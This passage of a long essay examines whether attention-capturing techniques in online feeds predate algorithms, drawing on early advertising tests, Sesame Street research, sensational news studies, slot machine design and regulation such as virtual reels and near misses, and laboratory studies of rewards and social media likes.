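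Hopkins was selling the method as well as describing it, and he gives few checkable figures. His claim that a test on a thousand customers shows almost exactly what a million will do is too confident. But he had no obvious motive for admitting how badly advertisers judged their own work. He writes that a mail-order advertiser's judgment errs "often nine times in ten", and that the appeals advertisers like best rarely win. So people were already finding winners by hand that experts hadn't predicted. If experts today fail to pick the winner of a headline test, that alone doesn't show that a machine discovered it.

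### Different payments, different winners

Hopkins's coupon tests also produced results that would surprise people used to feeds. Small type did better than large. He found that cheerful advertisements beat gloomy ones four to one, so he advised showing pretty teeth instead of bad ones. In the same decade, however, Listerine sold mouthwash very successfully by describing people whom nobody would marry. Hopkins called curiosity one of the strongest human incentives, and credited it with rescuing Puffed Wheat, a failing cereal until he advertised "Foods shot from guns". Yet he warned against "blind" headlines that conceal their subject, because they might attract many times as many readers, but mostly people who would never buy.

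Caples gave much the same advice in *Tested Advertising Methods* (1932), writing that curiosity works best when the headline also offers the reader something useful, and is seldom enough by itself. These men paid for space and earned from sales, so idle readers cost them money. A website that earns money each time a page loads makes as much from an idle reader as from a keen one. Mail-order advertisers had already tested the blind headline and largely rejected it. It could spread online without any new discovery about the human mind once there were businesses that profited from the readers Hopkins was trying to keep away.

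### Competing with a slide projector

In the late 1960s, the Children's Television Workshop was developing *Sesame Street* to teach three- to five-year-olds, many of them poor, who could wander off whenever they liked. The workshop's researchers, led by the psychologist Edward Palmer, therefore built a device, which they called the distractor, to compete with the programme for the children's attention.

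The researchers set up two screens side by side, with the programme on one and colour slides on the other. Liukas, in *How to get to Sesame Street*, reports that a new slide appeared every seven and a half seconds, showing pictures such as rainbows, buildings, leaves and Escher drawings. An observer watched the child's eyes and noted when they left the programme. One reading per slide would give 480 readings for an hour-long episode. The researchers could combine results from several children to graph attention through the episode and see which segment had lost the children's attention. They sometimes also recorded eye movements. For this, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cover Story*, children sat in barbershop-style chairs with their heads in a harness.

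The producers then changed the programme. *Guidelines for better children's television programming* (Horne, 1973), a dissertation by one of them, describes a continuing loop of production, testing, feedback and revision. It lists strong rhythm and rhyme, children on screen, disagreements and repeated attempts to do something among the features with high appeal. Monologues that delivered a message had low appeal. Liukas says the workshop released episodes only if they held more than 90% of children's attention against the slides. That fixed threshold does not fit well with Horne's account, in which the producers mostly used test results to improve later material.

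The executive producer, David Connell, had come from commercial television and at first doubted that anyone could research a programme moment by moment without making it boring. The programme's success largely answered that doubt. The researchers also tested whether children understood the material, not only whether they watched it. Most parents would endorse the result, so *Sesame Street* is not much of an attention exploit, but a maker of toy advertisements could have used the same two-screen distractor method.

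The split between *inherited* and *machine-surfaced* techniques is less clean than the names suggest. Many inherited techniques also became common because people slowly measured responses and kept what worked. This supports the argument about AI, because it is some reason to think that systematic search finds things experts miss. But it also weakens the argument, because a century of paid searching had probably already found most of the large effects that work on nearly everyone.

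The older methods mostly did not tailor material to individuals. Hopkins sometimes ran twenty different advertisements in twenty magazines, about as personal as print could get. The distractor averaged results over children, and a broadcaster had to show one programme to the whole country. A recommender can choose differently for each user, so if machine optimization has added anything to these earlier methods, it may well lie in matching items to people.

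### Three centuries of front pages

Single examples show that a technique is old, but not whether it was common or whether audiences elsewhere responded to it. For *Why Humans Value Sensational News* (2003), the psychologist Hank Davis and his colleague S. L. McLeod collected hundreds of sensational front-page stories, published in eight countries between 1701 and 2001, and sorted them by theme. The Washington Post reported that the themes were the same throughout. Davis and McLeod explain this by evolution, arguing that people who paid attention to violence, cheating and other people's reputations would have done better than people who ignored them.

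The sample is wide-ranging, but it contained only stories that were already sensational. It can show what sensational news was about in 1750, but not how much of it there was or how many readers wanted it. Themes are also broader than techniques. "Violence", for example, covers the Mannings, the *Maine* and many Old Testament stories.

In *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, Soroka, Fournier and Nir showed seven BBC video stories in random order to more than 1,000 people in 17 countries, including Chile, Ghana, India and Sweden. According to Rappler, sensors on the participants' fingers recorded their pulse and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. On average, participants had higher skin conductance and more variable heart rates during negative stories than during positive ones.

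The University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* reports that the difference was not statistically significant in every country and varied greatly from person to person. The researchers suggested that editors reconsider the old rule "if it bleeds, it leads". Sweating in response to a story also doesn't show that someone would choose to read it. However, LSE's *Why do we pay more attention to negative news than to positive news* (2015) mentions participants who said they wanted more positive news but still picked mostly negative stories online, which is close to the definition of an exploit, at least for them.

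Bad news may not attract people because it is bad. Lamberson and Soroka (2024), in *A Model of Attentiveness to Outlying News*, argue that people notice whatever is far from their expectations, and that bad news often qualifies because they expect things to go reasonably well. Because expectations change, the pull of bad news should change too. If they are right, the lasting technique is to surprise people, usually with bad news. Later headline tests also provide evidence on negativity, from far larger samples.

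*Cognitive attraction and online misinformation* (Acerbi, 2019) is the closest comparison with online material. Acerbi took ten prominent articles from each of 26 websites known for hoaxes and false news, and coded the 260 articles for themes that psychologists and anthropologists already thought made stories spread. Four other people each coded 50 of the articles and agreed with Acerbi on 85% to 89% of the judgments. Overall, 128 articles were negative, 110 neutral and 22 positive. The table gives the share of articles with each theme, next to an example at least 140 years older than the articles.

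| Theme | Share of articles | Much older example |
|---|---|---|
| Gossip, cheating, alliances | 50% | The *Town and Country Magazine*'s accounts of aristocratic affairs, from 1769 |
| Celebrities, mostly politicians | 48% | Press coverage of Queen Caroline's alleged adultery, 1820 |
| Threats | 28% | The Manning murder sheets, 1849 |
| Sex | 17% | Bennett's reports from the Jewett brothel, 1836 |
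| Disgust | 15% | *The String of Pearls*, the serial that put Sweeney Todd's victims into pies, 1846–47 |
| Things that defy basic intuitions | 13% | Mary Toft, who persuaded doctors that she had given birth to rabbits, 1726 |

One of the biggest false stories on Facebook in 2017 claimed that morgue workers had cremated a napping colleague by mistake. It drew more than a million likes, shares and comments. The street sellers Mayhew described sold similar stories.

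Acerbi calls the study exploratory, and it has no comparison group of true news, which is also full of threats and gossip. It counts how often each theme appears but doesn't test whether the theme attracted readers. Political articles fit the pattern less well, since only 19% of them had any theme besides gossip and celebrities, compared with 57% of the other articles. So the study supports only the claim that the false news of 2018 was largely about old subjects.

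### What shared themes leave open

Hoax sites may have arrived at the same subjects as old newspapers without copying them. The owner who published the story of the cremated employee might have studied the tabloids or might have invented it independently. Acerbi also points to a possibility that requires no intent. Sites that publish dull made-up stories get few visitors and close, so the surviving sites are full of disgust and danger even if their owners never thought about what attracts readers. To establish copying, a historian would need more direct evidence, such as a style guide, a patent that cites its model, or an employee who moved from one trade to the other.

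A technique counts as *inherited* if older media already used it, whether or not it was copied from them. Copying matters only for dividing credit between the publishers who supply murder stories and the software that promotes them.

Coding by theme can also miss techniques that nobody has identified yet, which matters more in the search for new exploits. Acerbi's coders looked for themes that researchers already knew about, and found at least one in 224 of the 260 articles. If any of the articles, including the other 36, held attention in a way nobody had noticed before, the coding sheet had no place to record it.

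## Slot machines and casinos: patents, regulators' records and fieldwork

Slot machine makers have had to explain their inventions to patent examiners and defend them before state regulators, so they left better records than tabloid editors did of who thought of a technique and what they expected it to do to people. Slots also came to dominate the business, rising from 35.7% of Nevada's gambling revenue in 1971 to 66.3% in 1990, according to Turdean's history of the machine, *Reimagining a Gambling Technology*. Rivlin (2004), writing in the New York Times, put the national share at more than 70%.

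### From springs to software

Charles Fey, a mechanic in San Francisco, built the ancestor of the modern slot machine, the Liberty Bell, around the turn of the twentieth century. The player put in a coin and pulled a handle to spin three reels. If the right symbols stopped on the *payline*, the line across the middle of the window, the machine paid at once. The game needed no skill, and players didn't have to wait for a dealer. Manufacturers copied the design for half a century with few changes.

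In 1964 the Chicago company Bally brought out Money Honey, a slot machine that could pay out up to 200 coins from a motorised container. Earlier machines paid 20 at most, and anyone who won more had to wait for an attendant to check the win and bring the rest in cash. Warren Nelson, a casino manager, recalled that the wait felt like the end of the game and tempted winners to leave with their money. Bally's engineers removed that stopping point, much as NBC did thirty years later when it squeezed its closing credits. Casino managers selected the design by buying the machines, and by 1967 Bally claimed 94% of sales in Nevada, though its promise that Money Honey was hard to cheat probably helped too.

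Bally's Nevada distributor, a veteran jukebox salesman named William Redd, pushed for machines that took several coins at once, paid on diagonal and zigzag lines, and played faster. Redd also wanted them to return more of the money. That sounds like a bad deal for the casino until one works out what the player loses in an hour:

average loss per hour = stake × games per hour × share the machine keeps

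A hypothetical slow $1 machine that keeps 15% of each bet and plays 400 games an hour costs the player $60 an hour. A faster one that keeps only 8% but plays 900 games costs $72. The player gets better odds on each game but loses more over an evening. Dollar machines that returned 90% to 95% of the money bet became some of the most popular in Nevada.

Casinos brought computers onto the floor mainly to stop theft. Cheating on slots cost $12 million in 1971, and managers kept their accounts by hand. One manager had a file card for each machine, and another employee recalled that the figures ran up to two weeks late. In the early 1970s a casino at Lake Tahoe wired about 1,000 machines to its computer centre, and Bally bought the system and improved it. At the Las Vegas Hilton, the system added $400,000 to $500,000 to revenue in its first year, mostly because employees pocketed fewer coins. By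 the mid-1980s managers were using these systems to see which machines earned most, which gave them a quick way to select games.

Players could cheat by shaking a machine or timing their pull, which gave engineers another reason to stop letting the reels decide the result. *Electronic gaming apparatus* (Lucero, Netley and colleagues, 1980) describes a Bally design in which electronics choose where each reel stops. Other inventors used a *random number generator*, a circuit that keeps producing unpredictable numbers. Redd left Bally with the rights to its video games and built the company that became International Game Technology (IGT). Its video poker machines had no reels, and Redd thought people liked them because they could make choices and feel they had helped themselves win.

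Bally had let a valuable business go, so people choosing among proposals could evidently miss a good one. Mirko Ernkvist's thesis on slot machine makers found that established companies tend to judge new technology by what mattered in the past (University of Gothenburg, 2009).

### How reel mapping works

Once a chip was choosing where the reels stopped, the reels no longer had to determine the odds. *Electronic gaming device utilizing a random number generator* (Telnaes, 1984), a patent filed in 1982, used this. Inge Telnaes, who had run Bally's research laboratory in Reno, wanted to offer bigger jackpots. On a machine with three reels, each with 20 *stops* (positions where the reel can come to rest), the rarest combination comes up on average once in 8,000 games (20 × 20 × 20). A casino that takes $1 a game can't offer a $10,000 prize at those odds. More reels or stops would lengthen the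 odds, but players could see the difference and thought large machines gave them a worse chance.

Telnaes instead gave the random number generator more numbers than the reel had stops. Each number points to one stop, and several numbers can share a stop. In the patent's example, a reel with 22 stops has 44 numbers. The cherry is on 2 of the 22 stops, so a player who studied the reel would expect it 9.1% of the time. But it has only 3 of the 44 numbers, so it comes up 6.8% of the time. Telnaes wrote that it was important to make a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has".

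The full list of numbers is a *virtual reel*. *Slot Machines* (Harrigan, 2007) reproduces part of a real one, with 72 virtual stops behind 22 physical ones. The table below is based on it, but with only one jackpot symbol on the reel to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Position on the reel | Physical stops | Virtual stops |
|---|---|---|
| Jackpot symbol | 1 | 1 |
| Blank just above it | 1 | 5 |
| Blank just below it | 1 | 5 |
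| Everything else | 19 | 61 |
| Total | 22 | 72 |

Suppose a machine has three of these reels and pays the jackpot when all three jackpot symbols stop on the payline. From the visible reels, the odds appear to be 1 in 10,648 (22³). The real odds are 1 in 373,248 (72³), about 35 times longer.

The window also shows the symbols just above and below the payline. When a blank next to the jackpot symbol stops on the line, the player sees the jackpot symbol just above or below it, which is a *near miss*. On each reel this happens in 10 spins out of 72, while the jackpot symbol lands on the line in only 1. The mapping therefore produces ten near misses for every hit, compared with two on an unmapped reel, where the symbol has one neighbour on each side.

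The effect is stronger over three reels. All three jackpot symbols appear somewhere in the window in 11³ (1,331) of the 373,248 combinations, or about one game in 280, and only one of those combinations pays the jackpot. At 1,000 games an hour, a player would see all three symbols three or four times an hour and win the jackpot about once in 373 hours. On unmapped reels, one in 27 such sightings would pay the jackpot.

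The patent deals with odds and never mentions near misses. Placing extra blanks on either side of a jackpot symbol, which the industry calls *clustering*, is a separate decision, and Harrigan points out that a designer could leave it out. Harrigan's figures also weaken the argument that large prizes required long odds. In the four games with published jackpots, the top prize for a one-coin bet was 1,000 credits or less, which a machine with ordinary reels could easily have paid.

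Turdean reports that in 1984 the first 108 virtual-reel machines at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas made twice the profit of a similar number of ordinary machines. The virtual-reel machines were new and advertised bigger jackpots, so we can't tell from their takings how much of the gain came from misleading reels. But the total was probably enough for a casino manager deciding what to buy.

### What Nevada banned and what it left legal

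Nevada's Gaming Control Board held a hearing on virtual reels in 1983, and the transcript that Harrigan quotes shows how well the industry understood them. Bally's distributor wrote that players would be "visually misled", but added that Bally would design such machines too if the board approved them. Ray Pike, a lawyer for IGT, worried that jackpot symbols would appear beside the payline far more often than on it, which he called false advertising. He also said that IGT would certainly want to do this if the board allowed it, because it was "a competitive advantage". The machines before the board did not use this technique, known as clustering, and the board approved virtual reels unanimously.

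People therefore proposed the near miss knowing what it was for. Competition then gave each company a reason to adopt it, even one whose own lawyer had called it deceptive.

The next dispute, in 1988 and 1989, was over machines from Universal, a Japanese manufacturer. Their software first determined whether the player had won. If the player had lost, it chose from a table of losing displays, often picking one with jackpot symbols on the payline itself. Ed Allen, who ran the state's testing laboratory, objected that a careful player ought to be able to estimate the odds by counting the symbols that landed on the payline over many games. Universal's feature made that impossible. Frank Schreck, the company's lawyer, answered that its competitors did the same thing above and below the payline, and that the difference was only one of degree.

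The Nevada Gaming Commission voted 4 to 1 against Universal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says*, the company had until the end of the year to alter nearly 10% of the state's 122,000 machines. But the commission took no action against clustering. Allen had testified that clustered machines still chose every stop at random, and one commissioner said that nearly every machine in Nevada had near misses of some kind and hoped nobody would tinker with them.

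The new rule prohibited a "variable secondary decision" that affects the result shown to the player. It banned near misses that software picked after the player had lost, but allowed those a designer had built into the reel map beforehand. Schreck had a point, since a player can't see that difference. Other regulators set different limits. Ontario's 2007 draft standards allowed a jackpot symbol to appear next to the payline up to 12 times as often as on it, so the reel in the table would have passed. Australia and New Zealand prohibited displays that improperly suggested a near miss.

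### Twenty bets at once

Video screens let designers draw lines far more elaborate than Redd's zigzags. *Your Book Review*, an anonymous review of a book on Las Vegas slot machines, describes games with 50 or more lines, some so convoluted that no player would think of them unaided.

If a player bets one credit on each of 20 lines and one line pays 7, the player has lost 13 credits, but the machine flashes its lights and plays its music as if for a win. This is called a *loss disguised as a win*. The player would have heard nothing after betting all 20 credits on a single losing line.

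Extra lines also make small prizes much more frequent, even though the odds on each line stay the same. Suppose each line has a 1 in 20 chance of paying 7 credits, and the lines are independent (a simplification, because real lines share symbols). Someone who plays one line gets a small prize in 5% of games, while someone who plays all 20 gets at least one in 64% of games (1 − 0.95²⁰). But the player needs three small prizes to win back more than the 20 credits staked. Leaving aside rarer and larger prizes, the player comes out ahead in under 8% of games, and in 57% the machine presents a net loss as a win.

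A cautious player who bets on fewer lines will sometimes see winning combinations on lines they didn't choose. Finding out whether near misses and disguised losses make people play longer requires laboratory tests.

### Speed, cards and time on device

Coins were slow to insert and gave players a moment to notice what they were spending. A manufacturer's product list from about 1990, now in the files of the Alaska Legislature, already includes player-tracking systems and bill acceptors, which let people feed in banknotes. Buttons replaced handles, and credits on a screen replaced coins in a tray. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll reports in *Addiction by Design* (2012) that a game could take as little as three to four seconds.

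Schüll also heard manufacturers at a trade show talk about "time on device", which is how long a gambler stays at a machine. This measure resembles the watch time that video sites track, and it changed the standard for a good game. A gambler who loses $100 in ten minutes may go home, but one who loses it slowly, with many small wins, stays in the casino and may come back the next day.

The early computer systems recorded what each machine earned, but not who was playing. Casinos then introduced loyalty cards, which gamblers put in the machine so that the casino could record how much each person bet and reward them with free meals and rooms. Schüll reports that nearly 82% of gamblers who lived in Las Vegas belonged to a loyalty club. The card records let a casino follow one person across many machines and visits, roughly as a website does with an account.

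### Experiments on customers and on carpets

With those records, casinos could also run proper experiments. Gary Loveman left Harvard Business School in 1998 to help run the casino company Harrah's. In a 2003 Harvard Business Review article, he described a test on two similar groups of frequent slot players from Jackson, Mississippi. One group received a typical $125 casino offer of a free room, two steak meals and $30 in chips. The other received only $60 in chips. The cheaper offer led to far more gambling.

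This was an A/B test on gamblers. It replaced an older form of trial and error at the same company. Turdean recounts that managers moved a group of $1 machines three or four times until one spot suddenly did well. But Loveman's test compared offers sent by post, and people had devised both of them.

Casino layout was based on a weaker kind of evidence. Bill Friedman, a former gambler who had managed casinos, spent years comparing Nevada casinos to see which filled their floors with players. In *Designing Casinos to Dominate the Competition* (2000), he turned the results into 13 principles, including that low ceilings work better than high ones and that a maze of machines works better than long, straight aisles. Friedman also thought the gambling equipment should be the main decoration and start right inside the door.

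Comparing whole casinos is less reliable than Loveman's method, because a crowded casino with low ceilings may also have a better location or cheaper drinks. The Bellagio, which opened in 1998 with high ceilings and lavish decoration, broke several of Friedman's principles and still did very well. His principles are good evidence of what casino designers believed and when, but they don't reliably show that a maze makes people gamble longer.

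### What Schüll saw and heard

Schüll did her research in Las Vegas between 1992 and 2007, including an unbroken stay of eighteen months. She went to Gamblers Anonymous meetings, interned at a clinic for problem gamblers, and interviewed the executives and designers who made the machines.

Mollie, who took room reservations at a large casino hotel, told Schüll that she wasn't playing to win. She wanted "to stay in that machine zone where nothing else matters", and when she won she put the money back in. A young waitress who played nickel machines in supermarkets and an affluent businessman who played dollar machines described the experience in almost the same words. At the trade show where Schüll heard manufacturers discuss time on device, a game developer said that newer products let players "really get into that zone".

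Most of the industry people she interviewed strictly separated their work from addiction. Connie Jones, IGT's director of responsible gambling, said that the company's designers "don't even think about addiction" and were thinking about beating Bally. Jones meant this as a defence, but it also describes how competition can select for harmful machines without anyone intending harm. Critics of recommender algorithms often describe the same process, but here it worked through sales figures and rival engineers, without learning software.

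Customers who spend more have more influence on that kind of selection. Schüll cites estimates that problem gamblers provide between 30% and 60% of gambling revenue, although only a few per cent of the population have a gambling problem. If casinos keep the machines that earn the most, they largely keep the ones that get problem gamblers to spend. A feed that ranks by total watch time would similarly give extra weight to its heaviest users, including any who wish they could stop.

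Fieldwork like this can show what designers said they were trying to do, and they often spoke more candidly than they would in court. It can also show that some gamblers play mainly to keep playing, which a casino's records couldn't show. But it can't establish how many do. Schüll didn't try to draw a random sample, and she met most of the gamblers through Gamblers Anonymous and the clinic, where people may pick up one another's ways of describing the problem.

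Interviews also cannot settle whether the machines cause addiction. Schüll argues that addiction develops through the interaction between person and machine, while the American Gaming Association, the industry's lobby, places the problem "within the individuals". Schüll cites a 2002 study in which regular video gamblers became addicted in about one year, compared with three and a half years for other gamblers. That counts somewhat against the lobby's view, but the gamblers who chose fast machines may have differed from the others from the start.

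### Did casinos get there before the feeds?

Casinos were clearly first with continuous play. Bally had removed the wait for an attendant by 1964, and by the 1990s designers were openly trying to lengthen sessions. Casinos also tracked individual behaviour before social media existed. The case that they were first with testing is weaker, because Loveman's experiments date from about the time websites began running their own, and mail-order advertisers had been comparing versions of their advertisements since before the First World War.

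Some important features of gambling did not carry over to feeds. A gambler's session ends when the money runs out, but someone scrolling a feed spends only time, so nothing comparable stops them. The odds also work differently. Nevada's rules, reprinted with changes in the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Proposed Amendments to Nevada Gaming Commission Regulation 14* (2025), require a machine to be set to return at least 75% of bets over the long run and forbid it from changing how it works based on how much money it has actually kept. On a feed, nobody fixes the chance that the next post will be good. That chance depends on what other people have posted and on the ranking, which changes as the user reacts.

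The largest difference is personal selection. A slot machine, like a newspaper or a broadcaster, traditionally offered everyone the same thing. The earlier casino records are therefore evidence against any claim that software discovered unpredictable rewards or endless sessions, but they provide little evidence about whether personal selection has produced anything new.

Harris compares pull-to-refresh with a slot machine, and the anonymous reviewer describes scrolling through TikTok to reach something like the gamblers' zone. Both point out a likeness, but neither shows that app designers took these ideas from casinos. The gambling records do document one case in which technology passed from games to gambling. In the 1970s Redd bought Nutting Associates, the California company where Nolan Bushnell had developed the first coin-operated video arcade game before leaving to found Atari.

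Casinos may also have borrowed ideas from the web. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Proposed Amendments to Regulation 14* (2015) introduced the term "identifier" for a verifiable fact about a player, such as how often they buy something or how skilled they are. Nevada now lets a machine use identifiers to decide which games to offer that player. By 2015 Facebook had been ranking posts for each user for years.

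## Laboratory tests of near misses, disguised losses and unpredictable rewards

IGT's lawyer was stating the industry's belief about gamblers when he told Nevada's regulators that near misses gave a company a competitive advantage. That belief could be wrong, because manufacturers can copy a useless feature from one another for decades if it comes on a popular machine. A technique that has no effect is not an attention exploit, whatever its origin. Psychologists have tried to measure how the best-known gambling techniques affect people, starting with the oldest, the unpredictable reward.

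### What reward schedules do

In early experiments, the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave an animal a food pellet either every time it pressed a bar or never. Then he tried rewarding only the first press made at least a minute after the last pellet. He was amazed that the number of presses went up, according to the 2015 edition of Ferster and Skinner's *Schedules of Reinforcement*. Next he rewarded the animal after a fixed number of presses, in sessions that sometimes lasted 24 hours.

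Psychologists call a rule of this kind a *schedule of reinforcement*. Ratio schedules are based on the number of responses, and interval schedules are based on elapsed time. Either can be fixed or vary around an average. The response patterns in the table come from Macmillan's *Schedules of Reinforcement and Response Patterns*, a textbook figure based on Skinner's data.

| Schedule | Example of what earns a reward | Typical pattern |
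|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every fifth press | Fast, with a pause after each reward |
| Variable ratio | An unpredictable number of presses, five on average | Fast and steady, with hardly any pause |
| Fixed interval | The first press after one minute | Slow after a reward, then faster as the minute runs out |
| Variable interval | The first press after an unpredictable wait | Moderate and steady |

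Popular accounts tend to exaggerate this result. The news site Quartz wrote that Skinner's animals began pressing compulsively all the time once treats came only sometimes. But animals on a fixed ratio also press fast, and making the ratio unpredictable mainly removes the pause after each reward.

A likely reason is that on a fixed ratio of five, the first four presses after a reward never earn anything, so it is a good time to rest. If every press instead has a 1 in 5 chance of a reward, the press just after a reward is as likely to earn one as any other. Slot machines work this way, so the player never has an obvious moment to stop.

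### Near misses and the wish to play on

In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) gave 40 volunteers a simplified slot machine with two reels of six pictures. On some plays the volunteer chose a picture on the left reel, and on others the computer chose it. The right reel then spun. On one play in six, it stopped on the chosen picture and the volunteer won 50p. On two in six, it stopped one position away, which counted as a near miss, and on the other three it stopped further away.

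After each play, the volunteers rated how pleased they were and how much they wanted to continue. If they had picked the picture themselves, a near miss pleased them less than a clear miss but made them want to continue more. Near misses did not have this motivating effect when the computer had picked the picture. Most of the effect came from plays in which the picture slid through the winning line and stopped just past it.

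Another 15 people played 180 rounds each in a brain scanner. Near misses raised activity in the ventral striatum and the anterior insula, two regions that also responded to wins. This happened no matter who had chosen the picture, so activity there can't by itself explain why only self-chosen near misses made people want to keep playing.

Clark and colleagues suggest that near misses wrongly trigger a kind of learning that evolved for skills. Someone who just misses at target practice is probably improving and has good reason to try again, but a slot machine player who just misses isn't improving. Wanting more of something while enjoying it less is also close to the definition of an exploit. However, the volunteers only rated their wish to continue, and players on ordinary slot machines don't choose the winning symbol.

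### Do near misses make people play longer?

To measure persistence, researchers usually let people win for a while, secretly stop all the wins, and count how many more times they play. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) reviewed these experiments and found problems with the two most-cited ones.

In the first, from 2001, Kassinove and Schare showed three groups near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of plays. After the wins stopped, the groups played an average of 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 more times. The 30% group's standard deviation was 11.5, larger than its average, so a few persistent people may have produced most of the difference. The near misses stopped when the wins did, so participants saw none while the researchers measured their persistence.

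In the second, from 2003, Côté and colleagues kept showing near misses to one group after the wins had stopped, and that group played longer. But the first part of the experiment had included 12 near misses and 9 wins, and every win came straight after a near miss, so a near miss was followed by a win 75% of the time. People who noticed this had a good reason to keep playing, which they would not have in a casino.

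Other attempts mostly failed. Ghezzi and colleagues ran three experiments and found an effect of near-miss frequency in only one, where the most effective rate was 66%. Casino records from 36 players of electronic roulette showed no evidence that near misses led to more bets or longer play. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* still presents the 30% result as established.

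Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own test with students, who paid 5 cents a play and won 40 cents on one play in five. After 300 plays, near misses replaced the wins for some students, and losses that looked less like wins replaced them for others. Of the 296 students, 178 reached this stage, and those who saw the extra near misses did not play significantly longer than the others. The result was about 2.4 times as likely if near misses make no difference as if they do, which is weak evidence that they make no difference. Eight pigeons gave similarly unclear results in each of two versions. They pecked less with near misses in one version (613 pecks against 784) and more in the other (678 against 573).

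Many students in both groups played more than 100 times after the wins had stopped, losing money they had already earned. Until then the software had given them three wins in every 15 plays, so no losing streak could have lasted longer than 24 plays. Psychologists have long known that people and animals persist after irregular rewards end. The students' behaviour fits that pattern, with or without near misses, although the experiment had no group with regular rewards for comparison.

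A last experiment makes the failures to find an effect less convincing. Eight more pigeons learned that one coloured signal meant food, and they pecked almost exclusively at that signal. Yet when the food stopped, showing them the signal on 80% of trials kept them responding no longer than showing it on 20%. If such a clear signal of food doesn't prolong responding, this method may be unable to detect the effect of a near miss, which is also a reason to distrust the positive results from 2001 and 2003.

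There is better evidence that near misses make people want to keep playing than that they actually prolong play. Casino takings can't settle whether they do, because the virtual-reel machines also offered bigger jackpots, which could also have raised takings.

### How the body responds to a disguised loss

Losses disguised as wins depend on a simpler mistake, which is taking a loss for a win. Skin conductance, a sign of arousal, normally rises more after a win than after a loss. Dixon and colleagues measured it in novices playing a multiline slot machine. According to the summary in *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*, the novices responded as strongly to disguised losses as to real wins, and more strongly to both than to ordinary losses.

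But arousal can also come from frustration. Near misses raise skin conductance even though people dislike them. *Autonomic responses during Gambling* notes that studies disagree about whether near misses or wins produce the larger response. Dixon's result therefore doesn't prove that the novices thought they had won.

Slot players usually wait a little longer before the next spin after a win than after a loss. In a later experiment, reported in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) gave disguised losses on a simulated machine the same negative sound as ordinary losses. Players' pauses after disguised losses then became more like their pauses after ordinary losses, so the celebratory sounds were apparently at least part of the reason players mistook disguised losses for wins.

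The mistake can be large because most celebrations in the simplified 20-line game described earlier are for net losses. Someone who counts every celebration as a win is in effect playing on a much more generous schedule. The experiments on skin conductance and pauses show that the disguise works, which makes disguised losses a better-supported technique than near misses, but they don't show how much longer such a person stays at the machine.

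### Is a feed a slot machine?

The reward in this comparison can be either the likes people may get for posting or the good posts they may find while scrolling. The best evidence is about posting, which most users do much less often than scrolling.

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and three discussion forums. They adapted a theory of how quickly animals press levers. Posting often takes effort, but waiting means missing likes. If C is the cost of effort, R is the average rate of reward and τ is the time between posts, the combined cost is:

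cost = C/τ + Rτ

This is lowest when τ = √(C/R), so people who learn from likes should post sooner when likes are plentiful.

On Instagram, the gap between posts was about 18%, or eight hours, shorter when a user's estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, it was between 8% and 18% shorter. The learning model described about 70% of Instagram users better than a model in which likes made no difference.

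People might also post more when a site is busy, and a busy site would bring in more likes anyway. To rule this out, Lindström and colleagues had 176 people post memes for 25 minutes and controlled how many likes they got. Participants received 0 to 9 likes per post in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. They waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

The experiment is good evidence that likes influence posting, but not that unpredictable likes influence it more than predictable ones. Both halves of the experiment drew the number of likes at random from a range of ten, so they differed in the average but were equally unpredictable. A test of the slot-machine claim would give one group exactly ten likes every time and another group a random number from 0 to 20, averaging ten.

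Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, compared seven models on the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. The best-fitting model combined learning from likes with habit, a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace regardless of reward. It also fitted better than Lindström's model. Users posted again sooner after getting more likes than expected, but the most frequent posters relied more on habit. Neither reward learning nor habit was reliably related to wellbeing.

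A stronger version of the comparison treats heavy use as an addiction like compulsive gambling. Gunschera and colleagues (2026) looked for insensitivity to devaluation, which means continuing to work for a reward after it has lost its value. They did not find it in people who described themselves as addicted to social media, and conclude that their findings challenge the analogy with established addictions. People can regret the time they spend on social media without being addicted in this sense, so the result doesn't settle whether feeds contain exploits.

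### Unpredictability without a designer

Designers decided to count likes and display the total, but the total could be hard to predict without anyone deciding that it should be. In Turner's data, a typical user got about one like per post, with a standard deviation of about two. If likes had arrived independently at a constant rate, the standard deviation would have been about one. The actual numbers varied more because some posts are better than others, friends are sometimes asleep, and the ranking shows some posts to more people.

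Scrolling produces the same pattern. If each post has an independent 1 in 10 chance of being one the user enjoys, the user sees ten posts on average for each good one, but about 35% of the time the first ten are all disappointing. A chronological list of friends' posts would also give unpredictable rewards, as checking a letterbox did before it. So unpredictable reward, though *inherited*, could have reached feeds without anyone copying it from casinos.

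Ranking posts makes a feed's rewards somewhat more predictable. A recommender that predicted perfectly would put the best post first and the worst last, and the steady decline would give people a reason to stop. Real recommenders are bad at predicting what one person will respond to, so the good posts remain scattered. A feed may therefore resemble a slot machine partly because of these prediction errors.

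### Did Instagram hold back likes?

Companies could still make rewards less predictable on purpose. In January 2018 the Globe and Mail quoted Matt Mayberry, who worked for the Californian company Dopamine Labs, as saying that Instagram did this with likes. To get someone to visit more often, he said, Instagram would at first show only some of the likes they had received, so that they would be disappointed and check again soon. He called this common knowledge in the industry.

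According to Day, in *Instagram CTO Denies Tactics that Deliberately Exploit Human Psychology*, Mayberry was head of business development at Dopamine Labs, which made code to increase engagement with apps. He was not an Instagram employee, though he may have had good contacts, and he had a commercial reason to say that such methods were common and effective.

Mike Krieger, Instagram's co-founder and chief technology officer, denied on Twitter that Instagram hid likes to bring people back. Large services keep copies of their data on many machines, which don't all update at once. *Does Instagram withhold likes to increase usage* quotes him as saying that this lag "may mean things aren't instantaneous but not intentionally so". But he accepted that Instagram made choices about when to notify people, saying it tried to balance sending notifications promptly against sending too many.

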